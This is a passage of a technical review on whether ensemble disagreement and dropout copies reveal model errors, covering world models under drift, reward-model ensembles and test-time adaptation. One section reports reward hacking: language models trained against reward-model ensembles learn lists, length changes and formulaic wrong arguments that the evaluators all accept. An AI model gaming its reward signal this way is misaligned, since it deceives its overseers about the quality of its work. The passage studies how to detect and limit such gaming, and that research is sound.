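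Fellaji and colleagues blame the way ensembles approximate Bayesian inference. They prove that under exact inference, new data lower the mutual information on average if the examples are independent given the model's parameters. Young describes a case where the exact mutual information rises from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as the sample grows from 2 to 32 examples, but it measures uncertainty about a single hidden variable rather than all the parameters.

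Patterns in the training data can affect ensemble disagreement more than the amount of data does. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks on images of digits whose colour gave away the answer, then tested them on uncoloured digits. The members gave conflicting answers with nearly full confidence, so their disagreement was close to its maximum. Networks trained without the colour cue disagreed much less clearly on the same test images. When the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members disagreed at first but began to agree again as training continued.

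### Graph networks that barely disagree

Some network designs produce little disagreement from the start. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, such as roads in a traffic network, and each layer combines information from neighbouring items. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compared single graph networks with ensembles of five on eight datasets. In computer vision, ensembles typically assign about 20% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single model does. The graph ensembles gained less than 1% in classification and typically about 5% when predicting numbers.

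Most of the ensembles' gain in predicting numbers came from better predictions, not better uncertainty estimates. On two of three datasets, Vieira and colleagues got almost the same improvement by combining the ensemble's average prediction with the uncertainty of one randomly chosen member. When they tested the ensembles on shifted inputs, errors grew but the gain in likelihood stayed below 3%. On a map of traffic speeds, the ensemble scored worse than a baseline that gave every road the same average and uncertainty.

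Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothing. If a network fits the labelled items and its predictions change little between neighbours, it can't stray far from the labels unless some items are poorly connected to them. For networks that fit the labels exactly, the bound is

total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ is the upper limit on the average squared difference between neighbours' predictions, and E is the smallest variation the labels allow. The number λ is small when some unlabelled items are poorly connected to labelled ones. In the simplest case, one labelled item has one unlabelled neighbour, so E is 0 and λ is 1. If the mean squared difference between the two predictions is at most 0.01, the variance of the members' predictions for the unlabelled item is also at most 0.01, however wrong those predictions are.

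The bound covers predictions about individual items and does not by itself prove that trained networks are smooth. The ensemble's gain on the dataset where neighbours tend to differ was the largest of the regression tasks, at about 14%, which supports the explanation. The members' weights also differed enough that averaging them into one network generally gave worse results than a single member.

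### Ensembles that keep learning

Few studies have measured how an ensemble's diversity changes through continued training, and their results differ. *Virtual neural networks* (2026) measured the divergence between the predictions of 20 virtual networks, built on two physical ones, after every pass through a set of photographs. The divergence settled at a stable level and did not collapse. But the training data never changed, so the experiment did not test learning during drift.

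Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, comes closer to drift because the training data change with the system's behaviour. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, trained two networks to estimate the value of actions in a simple game and compared their internal activations every 500 episodes. The similarity rose and fell repeatedly, and was highest around episodes 1,000 and 3,000, when the average score was lowest. If the similarity of the networks' predictions followed the same pattern, disagreement would have been lowest when performance was worst. However, the comparison covers only one training run, and similar activations do not guarantee similar predictions.

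*Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an ensemble to estimate the value of a robot's actions. The variance among its members fell as new data arrived, as expected with learning. But when the original data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, the ensemble was overconfident outside that range. The amount of training also affects comparisons between studies. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), on robot world models, cautions that its ensemble members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, which affects their absolute level of disagreement.

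None of these experiments measured both disagreement and errors during a drift with a known starting point, so they can't show how often the members of an ensemble that learns online stop disagreeing while their errors grow.

### Keeping the members apart

One response to these problems is to build disagreement into the ensemble. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give each member a trainable network and a network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of their outputs, and training adjusts only the trainable network to make the sum fit the labels. Members with enough capacity agree on the training data, but their fixed networks help keep their predictions different elsewhere. If an agent has never received a reward, an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including places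 the agent has never visited. The fixed networks make such widespread agreement unlikely.

Osband and colleagues prove that the method gives exact Bayesian uncertainty for linear models with normally distributed noise, if the fixed weights are drawn from the distribution that describes prior beliefs about the true weights and each member trains on labels with its own added noise. An anchored version, which pulls each member's weights towards a random draw from the same distribution, is also exact in the linear case. In the two-weight example, both methods replace the arbitrary α with the assumed value of τ, which someone still has to choose well. Neither method prevents the collapse in Young's experiment, because a network that receives labels for region B can learn to cancel its fixed partner's output and predict 0.5 like the others.

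Fellaji and colleagues instead bias each member towards a different class. Their conflictual ensemble has ten networks for ten classes, and each bias works as if one fake example of the favoured class accompanied every 20 real examples. With little data, these biases make the members disagree strongly, but real examples gradually outweigh them.

| | Ensemble | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
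|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to more data that lowered disagreement | Ordinary | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| | Conflictual | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Steps to a larger model that raised disagreement | Ordinary | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| | Conflictual | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Score for telling wrong predictions from right ones | Ordinary | 93.4% | 82.6% | 74.8% |
| | Conflictual | 93.2% | 78.2% | 74.1% |

The conflictual ensembles behaved almost exactly as theory requires and were slightly more accurate on all three datasets. But their disagreement was no better at finding errors, and it was clearly worse on the house-number dataset. For a monitor, finding errors matters more than whether disagreement follows the expected trend.

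Other methods make ensemble members differ. *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) adds a term to the training objective that repels members from one another. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) deals with ensembles whose members share a frozen feature extractor and differ only in their final layers, which tend to learn similar functions. It trains the members to disagree on unfamiliar data. For data streams, *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models* (2025) describes ensembles whose members weight the same examples differently or use different subsets of the features.

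Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that members of a diverse ensemble can perform much worse than an agent trained alone. The members share their data, so each one learns mostly from actions that others chose.

Ensembles can still be useful in practice, because averaging several predictions can reduce errors even when the spread among them is a poor measure of ignorance. Ovadia and colleagues found ensembles to be the best calibrated method on distorted images. *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (Rajput, Schram and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble that kept learning. Its five models predicted how far the magnet coils of a fusion experiment bend, and each updated on a different length of recent history, from one run to 200. A single model that updated after each run made 80%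 smaller errors than a frozen one, and its calibration error was 7% instead of 22%. Averaging the five models reduced the prediction error by another 6%, or by 10% when the more certain models were given more weight. The uncertainty estimates came from a special final layer in each model, not from disagreement among the models, and Rajput and colleagues recalibrated them against measured values after every update.

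## Does ensemble disagreement rise when the world changes or a policy exploits the model?

In a simulator, robotics researchers know when a change begins and what the true outcome of every action is, so they can measure disagreement and errors together. A robot can plan with a world model, which predicts the outcome of each possible action. Engineers often train an ensemble of world models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that their predictions are unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), for example, uses disagreement to keep a robot away from situations that its world model has never encountered. Other methods train a policy, the rule that chooses the robot's actions, and subtract disagreement from its reward. Developers of language models use a similar penalty. Disagreement works as a warning only if it rises when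 the world changes, and as a penalty only if it is high wherever the policy can earn undeserved reward.

### A slippery floor

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak tested the warning on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. In their world model, a frozen image network turns each camera frame into a list of features. A predictor then estimates the features of the next frame from the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the planned action. They trained three predictors on random samples of 4,000 recorded episodes and measured disagreement as the spread of their predictions.

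An error in feature space is hard to interpret, so they also trained a probe to read the block's position from the features. The physical error is the distance in pixels between the position read from the predicted features and the true position in the simulator. The block is 120 pixels wide.

For each condition, they ran 200 pairs of simulations. Both runs in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but something changed partway through one run. The ensemble always predicted one step ahead from real frames, so its inputs could include evidence of the change. The table shows how many times larger each quantity was in the changed run than in the unchanged run. The observed prediction error is the distance between the predicted features and those of the actual frame.

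| Change | Physical error | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 5% of unchanged runs but only 2% of slippery ones. The shove couldn't affect disagreement at first, because the ensemble had not yet received a frame that showed it. Two steps later, the frames showed the displaced block, and disagreement fell to 0.74 times its normal level. The largest rise, to 1.13 times the normal level, came from a change in lighting that had no effect on the physics.

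Neither measurement error nor the block's speed explains these results. The probe's error was typically 4.8 pixels, large next to a typical prediction error of 7.9, but correcting for it raised the slippery-floor figure from 2.79 to 3.04. Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more, and the block moved about twice as far on the slippery floor. But when Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement fell by 14% to 45%.

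Disagreement was somewhat informative about error under familiar conditions. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. But a planner needs predictions further ahead, so it feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs. In these imagined sequences, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. A change in the world could not affect disagreement in these sequences, because the ensemble received only the first frame and the list of actions.

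### Members that ignore the same evidence

A frozen ensemble's disagreement can change only if its inputs change, and on the slippery floor they did. A simple classifier given three frames of features detected the change to a slippery floor with an AUROC of 0.77. To test whether the predictors used this evidence, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this raised the three members' errors by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised errors by 6% to 65% across the models and floors. The predictions therefore depend on what the earlier frames contain but hardly at all on how the block moved between them.

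The likely cause is the training data, in which the block moves only while the pusher touches it and friction never varies. The current frame and the action therefore almost determine the next frame, so the predictors can learn to predict it without using the block's motion. On a slippery floor, the block keeps sliding after contact, and all three ensemble members make the same mistake.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not fix this. Different starting weights change how members extrapolate from the information they use, but no member uses the block's response. This argument is convincing for ordinary ensembles but less certain for the randomised priors of Osband and colleagues. In that method, each member's fixed random network takes in the whole input, so unfamiliar motion could still make the members' predictions diverge. Khan and Šiljak list randomised priors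 and different image networks among the tests still to run. Their preferred remedy is a predictor that infers properties such as friction from recent history. They expect training with varied friction to fix this case but leave the same problem for anything else that stayed constant in training.

The three members had far less training than the published model, and their one-step errors were more than twice as large, which might have distorted the results. The paired design removes part of the problem, because dividing one run by the other cancels any uniform shift in disagreement. Khan and Šiljak also repeated the frame replacement on the published model. Removing the motion information on the slippery floor lowered its error by 2.5%, so the fully trained model doesn't use the block's motion either. But the published model is a single network and has no disagreement to measure, so nobody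 has directly observed how a fully trained ensemble would respond.

Observed prediction error detected the shoves much better than disagreement did. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 85% of the 80-pixel shoves, while disagreement caught 6%. But it can be measured only after the robot has acted, so a planner can't use it to identify which imagined plans rest on unreliable predictions. Hong's experiments with the same kind of signal also show that it can miss slow or periodic drift.

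### When imagined futures drift back to familiar ground

Disagreement has done better in some other world models. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studied a simulated running robot using five predictors that shared a frozen image network. When a policy for the task chose the actions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with errors in the predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. In two other families of world models, it was 0.776 and 0.417. The robot's physics never changed, so these correlations measure how well disagreement ranks predictions by error in an unchanged world.

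Vakalis also tried to correct disagreement by combining it with a measure of distance from the training data. The combination ranked errors slightly better in the family Vakalis designed it for and slightly worse in the other two.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a further problem with long imagined sequences in the recurrent world models behind Dreamer, a method that trains policies on imagined experience. They trained these models on four simulated robot tasks, five times each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next internal state. They then started 50-step imagined sequences from familiar and unfamiliar states and carried out the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

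In the sequences from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of sequences from familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further and further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues explain this as an attraction towards regions with plenty of training data. The world model's predictions lead back to those regions, where the ensemble members agree about each next step, even if the real robot would end up elsewhere. The evidence for the attraction is visual, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a firm conclusion. The measured gap between falling disagreement and growing error doesn't depend on that explanation.

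The imagined sequences also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suspect that the familiar regions contain mostly successful behaviour, since the training data come from an increasingly skilled policy. A policy trained on such sequences would learn from inflated rewards, and a penalty on disagreement would not correct them. In Khan and Šiljak's world model, by contrast, disagreement kept growing over 50 imagined steps, but it became worse at ranking errors.

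### How optimisation finds shared errors

Training a policy makes shared errors more harmful because it selects for high predicted reward, even where the prediction is too high. The clearest examples come from language-model training. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. After enough training, scores often keep rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. Ensembles are a common defence, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes them as the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

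Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking their average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. Here is how these rules would treat three responses, with invented scores from three reward models and a multiple of 0.5:

| Response | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
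|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 2 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Poor response that one model overrates | 0 | 0, 0, 9 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Poor response that all models overrate | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average scores the second response above the good one, while the other two rules correctly score it lower. All three rules give the highest score to the third response, whose disagreement is zero. A policy trained against the penalty will produce fewer responses like the second and more like the third. Average disagreement then falls without any improvement in quality. This is signal suppression even though the reward models are frozen, because policy updates change their inputs.

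Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case. Suppose each of J models makes an error with two independent parts, one that it shares with the others and one of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(own).

Disagreement does not depend on the error that the models share. If the shared variance is 0.25 and each model's own variance is 1, an ensemble of five has an error variance of 0.45 and an expected disagreement of 0.80. With fifty models, the error variance is 0.27 and the expected disagreement is 0.98. Adding models can never bring the error variance below 0.25, and the expected disagreement would be the same if the shared variance were ten times larger.

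No other statistic calculated from the scores can reveal the shared part either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by raising the true quality of some responses, lowering that of others, and adjusting the shared error by the opposite amounts, which leaves every score the same. So no one can tell a good response from one that all the models overrate using the scores alone. That requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors.

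The harm grows with the amount of search. The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose all the responses are equally good and the reward models' only error is one they all share, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The winning score is then too high by 0.77 on average with 10 responses and by 1.93 with 10,000, but disagreement is zero in both cases. Afrin and Shihab show that, under fairly general conditions, the expected overstatement grows no faster than the square root of log n.

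Reinforcement learning can amplify errors much more strongly. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original language model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the best possible policy under such a penalty. That policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a response's reward is too high by 1, its probability relative to an equally good response with a correct reward rises by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

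The same analysis shows that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true performance approaches what it would be with the average reward model that the training procedure produces. Reward hacking disappears if individual errors cancel in that average, but if a shared bias remains, adding models only brings the policy closer to the one that exploits that bias.

### What reward-model ensembles have achieved

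Coste and colleagues obtained some of the most encouraging results. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, and reversed 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation entirely, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy.

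In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later found that one network with three output layers gave similar results to three full reward models while using much less compute.

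Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and were less optimistic. Gleave and Irving had earlier found little benefit from reward ensembles, possibly because all the members started from the same pretrained language model. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed more on the outputs of a policy that had trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Disagreement can therefore reveal that a policy is exploiting one reward model's errors.

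Diverse pretraining also made the ensembles more useful. On a summarisation task, summaries picked by a pretraining-diverse ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for an average single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Evaluation by a separate language model also favoured ensembles overall, but showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

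Even the diverse ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded overall quality. When it rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gives a summary fewer chances to be wrong. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

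Penalising disagreement also brought little benefit over simple averaging in their experiments. Afrin and Shihab found the same when they used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the disagreement penalty for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points on average. Correct answers were rare because a small language model wrote the answers, so larger differences might appear in other tests.

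Longer training can undo an ensemble's early gains. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. Four evaluators, the model itself and three frozen language models from other developers, were asked whether each answer was correct, and the reward depended on the average log-probability they gave to "yes". Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. The reward did not penalize disagreement among the evaluators, but such a penalty would have had little effect on answers they all accepted.

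Some newer methods replace the ensemble with a different estimate of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes reward models that predict a probability distribution over scores, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses held-out preference data to calibrate an interval around each score. Both still rely on preference data that may not resemble the responses a policy produces after long optimisation. Rentschler and Roberts instead showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

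## Can dropout and other copies of an adapting model reveal its error?

An ensemble that keeps learning takes a lot of computation because every member needs updating, whereas MC dropout makes its slightly different copies from a single network. Researchers still dispute whether the spread of the copies' answers measures what a model doesn't know. Under certain assumptions, however, the rate at which copies disagree equals their error rate, so a monitor could use disagreement to estimate error.

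### Why dropout looked Bayesian

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave MC dropout its theoretical basis. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over a network's weights and uses the training data to narrow it into the posterior. The prediction averages over networks drawn from the posterior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a simpler distribution.

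Dropout offers one way to estimate a model's uncertainty. It randomly keeps each unit or sets its outgoing weights to zero, which defines a distribution over the network's weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, in effect minimises the gap between this distribution and the posterior of a known probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. The uncertainty estimate is the variance of the predictions across repeated draws plus a constant for noise in the data, and it works for any network already trained with dropout.

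In one experiment, networks trained on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air had to predict values far beyond the period of the data. The standard network confidently predicted an implausible value. The MC dropout average was wrong too, but the predictions around it were widely spread. This spread kept increasing away from the data with one common activation function and levelled off with another.

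### A spread that need not shrink

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution need not narrow, and Osband and colleagues later proved a simple version of this claim. Dropout training minimises an average over the examples. Duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change that average, so the best weights and the spread of the predictions stay the same. They call this result "somewhat contrived", but it shows that a fixed dropout rate doesn't adjust for the amount of data.

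A model with a single weight shows the problem. Suppose every input is 1, the labels average 2 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the weight has a standard normal prior. Dropout keeps the learned weight, m, half the time, so the model predicts either m or 0. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), derives formulas for linear models that give m = 2N/(N + 1) after N examples. The predictions then have a standard deviation of m/2, compared with 1/√(N + 1) for the exact posterior.

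| Examples | Dropout spread | Exact posterior spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The average dropout prediction is also wrong, at about 1 instead of 2, because no other weight can compensate when dropout turns off the only one. In a larger network, many units contribute to the prediction. With 100 identical units, the average would be 1.98 and the spread 0.20, but once data were plentiful, more data would change neither figure.

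Gal proposes tuning the dropout rate along with the weights, using gradient descent during training. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear models the best rate goes to zero as data accumulate, and the spread disappears. The chapter acknowledges that a fixed rate is a problem for systems that keep learning, since engineers would have to retrain them repeatedly with smaller rates.

Osband and colleagues reply that this doesn't guarantee how fast the spread shrinks or how close it comes to the exact answer. The one-weight model supports their point. By the chapter's own formulas, its spread with a tuned dropout rate falls to about 0.0002 after ten examples, when it should be 0.30. Tuning therefore makes this model much too confident, although a fixed rate leaves it much too uncertain.

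Dropout can also give the true model a probability of zero, as Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues found in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021). A model with ten weights has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dropout copies, and in their test none of these was the true model. They also point out that users choose the dropout rate by hand, often to get the best accuracy, although it controls the spread. Newer variants may avoid some of these faults. *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a version whose spread does narrow with more data and whose 90% intervals contain the truth nearly 90% of the time.

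These criticisms are serious if we use the spread of the copies' predictions to measure the model's ignorance, but estimating an error rate requires something different from the copies.

### When disagreement equals error

Suppose a random process can produce many copies of a classifier, for example by training from new starting weights or by dropping random units. For a given input, let q(k) be the share of copies that choose class k. Two assumptions are needed:

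- The copies are independent draws from the process.
- Their vote shares are calibrated. Among all inputs where class k gets a share q of the votes, k is the correct answer for a fraction q.

Now take two copies at random. One chooses class k with probability q(k), and the other chooses a different class with probability 1 − q(k). Adding up the classes gives

probability of disagreement = Σ q(k) (1 − q(k)).

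To find the error rate, compare one copy with the correct answer. Calibration makes class k correct with probability q(k), and the copy misses it with probability 1 − q(k), so

probability of error = Σ q(k) (1 − q(k)).

The two sums are equal because, under calibration, the correct answer has the same distribution as the vote of one more copy. The disagreement rate averaged over all inputs therefore equals the error rate, and engineers can measure disagreement without labels.

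On inputs where 70% of the copies vote for one class and 30% for another, two random copies disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the first class is correct for 70 of 100 such inputs and the second for the other 30, a random copy gets 30% of the 70 wrong and 70% of the 30 wrong, which makes 21 + 21 = 42 errors. The error rate of one random copy is therefore also 42%, though a majority vote would be wrong for only 30 of the inputs.

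Suppose an update then raises the first class's share of the votes to 99%, but the correct answers don't change. The copies now disagree on only 2% of these inputs, but a random copy still gets about 30 of the 100 wrong, nearly all of them from the second class. The copies can still be independent draws, so the assumption that fails is calibration. Adaptation can easily cause this, because many methods update the model specifically to lower its entropy. Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged also breaks calibration.

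### Correcting for overconfidence

Jiang and colleagues proposed this equality for separately trained networks. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to models that update on unlabelled data while in use, comparing the current model's answers with those of ten dropout copies. The argument still holds if the full model always gives the majority answer. In the 70/30 example, a random copy would disagree with the full model 30% of the time, and the full model would be wrong 30% of the time.

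To handle overconfidence, AETTA uses a common symptom of failed adaptation, which is that the model starts to give most inputs the same few answers. It averages the predicted probabilities over all copies and all images in a batch, then calculates the entropy E of this average. The largest possible value, E_max, is the logarithm of the number of classes. The estimate is

estimated error = disagreement × (E_max / E)³.

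If predictions spread evenly over 100 classes, the factor is 1. If a failing model confidently spreads them over only ten, E is half of E_max and the factor is 8, so 5% disagreement becomes an estimated error rate of 40%. Lee and colleagues derive a corrected equality that supports this kind of scaling, but they leave out one of its terms because they lack the information to calculate it. They compared exponents from 0 to 5 on one benchmark. An exponent of 0, which means no correction, often gave poor estimates, but results varied little once the exponent was large enough. They used an exponent of 3 in the other experiments.

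The tests covered six adaptation methods: TENT, EATA, SAR, CoTTA, RoTTA and SoTTA. The images came from CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Each benchmark has 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, all tested at the highest strength. The model adapted to each corruption separately in one setting and, in the continual setting, went through all 15 in a row without a restart. AETTA estimated the model's accuracy on each batch of 64 images before the model learned from it.

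The table shows the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates in the continual setting, in percentage points, averaged over the six adaptation methods.

| Basis of the estimate | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Disagreement between successive checkpoints | 23.9 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Accuracy on labelled original images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
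| Agreement with the original model on perturbed images | 20.5 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

Average confidence estimated accuracy worst when adaptation failed. On the 100-class benchmark, it was off by 58 points for TENT and 77 for EATA, even after temperature scaling, while AETTA was off by 6 and 4. Accuracy on 1,000 labelled original images was off by only 1.7 points for EATA, presumably because the collapsed model could no longer classify the original images either. It was off by 46 points for CoTTA, which had not collapsed but was much less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones.

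AETTA was unreliable in some settings. When EATA adapted to each corruption of the 100-class benchmark separately, AETTA's estimates were off by 20 points, while the comparison with the original model was off by only 8. With a larger network on the 1,000-class benchmark, again one corruption at a time, AETTA's estimates were off by 28 points for RoTTA and 37 for SoTTA, while average confidence was off by 24 and 18.

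### Streams that really contain few classes

AETTA's correction assumes that a healthy model gives varied answers. That suits these benchmarks, whose test sets contain equal numbers of every class, but a wildlife camera may photograph little except deer for weeks. If a 100-class model is confident, calibrated and right 95% of the time on inputs from only ten equally common classes, its copies disagree on about 5% of the images. AETTA would multiply this by 8 and report an error rate of 40%. The batch alone gives no way to tell whether the inputs come from only ten classes or the model has collapsed onto ten classes.

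Small batches can produce the same skew. Confident predictions for 64 images can cover at most 64 of 1,000 classes, so the factor would be at least 4.6 even if every prediction were correct. Less confident predictions spread probability over more classes, which lowers the factor.

The correction has the opposite weakness when the copies agree completely, because multiplying zero disagreement by any finite factor still gives zero. A model that gives the same wrong answer under every dropout pattern would therefore have an estimated error of zero. AETTA's small estimation errors on the collapsed EATA models suggest that their dropout copies still disagreed enough for the correction to work.

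### Why checkpoints make poor copies

Disagreement between a model and its previous version is a poor measure of the model's error, although the system already has both and doesn't need to make another copy. One update usually changes few predictions. If it changes 1% of them, the two versions disagree on 1% of the inputs, whether the model is wrong 5% or 95% of the time. The comparison also misses errors that the model learned earlier, because both versions make them.

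This breaks the independence assumption. On the continual 100-class benchmark, EATA's successive checkpoints almost always agreed even though almost all of their answers were wrong, so the accuracy estimate was 94 points too high. When Lee and colleagues used separately trained networks, as in the original method, the estimate's average error was 8.2 points instead of 54.4. Most of the checkpoint method's failure therefore came from the choice of copies, although separate networks still did somewhat worse than AETTA and require the original training data.

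### Resetting the model when the estimate falls

To act on the accuracy estimates, Lee and colleagues built a rule that restores the model's original weights when five consecutive estimates are lower than the five before them, or when the estimate falls below 20%. They compared it with restoring the weights after every batch, at every change of corruption, or when a running average of the entropy fell below a fixed threshold. A real system could not reset at every change, because it would not know when the corruption changes. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

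| Adaptation method | AETTA | Every batch | Every change of corruption | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | +36.8 | +33.6 | +38.9 | +24.1 |
| EATA | +48.6 | +51.3 | +22.2 | 0.0 |
| SAR | −5.7 | −7.0 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| CoTTA | +1.6 | +1.7 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| RoTTA | −6.0 | −22.6 | −7.6 | −2.0 |
| SoTTA | −5.0 | −26.4 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | +11.7 | +5.1 | +8.7 | +3.7 |

AETTA's average gain comes almost entirely from TENT and EATA, which had failed badly. Across the other four methods, its resets lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. A harder kind of corruption can lower accuracy even when adaptation is working, which can trigger an unnecessary reset that discards useful adaptation. Better timing would not prevent all of the damage, since resetting exactly when the corruption changed also hurt SAR and RoTTA.

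The entropy rule did not help EATA, although restoring the weights after every batch raised EATA's accuracy by 51 points. The rule's fixed threshold came from work on SAR and did not transfer to EATA.

An engineer who knew that an adaptation method was stable would do better without AETTA's resets. They make more sense for a method that might collapse. An engineer could also respond to a suspicious estimate by getting a few labels. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) examines when to request labels for an adapting model under a limited budget.

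### When adaptation makes accuracy easier to predict

Adaptation can also make a model's accuracy easier to estimate. Earlier researchers had noticed that if they plotted many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lay close to a straight line. The rate at which pairs of models agreed usually followed nearly the same line. This pattern, called agreement-on-the-line, is useful because agreement requires no labels. Engineers can fit the line to agreement rates and then use a model's accuracy on familiar, labelled data to read off its accuracy on shifted data:

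Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the relation linear, and a and b come from the agreement rates. If a = 0.76 and b = 0, a model that is 92% accurate on familiar data should be about 86% accurate on shifted data. This method only requires agreement and accuracy to follow the same line, while the disagreement equality requires disagreement to equal error.

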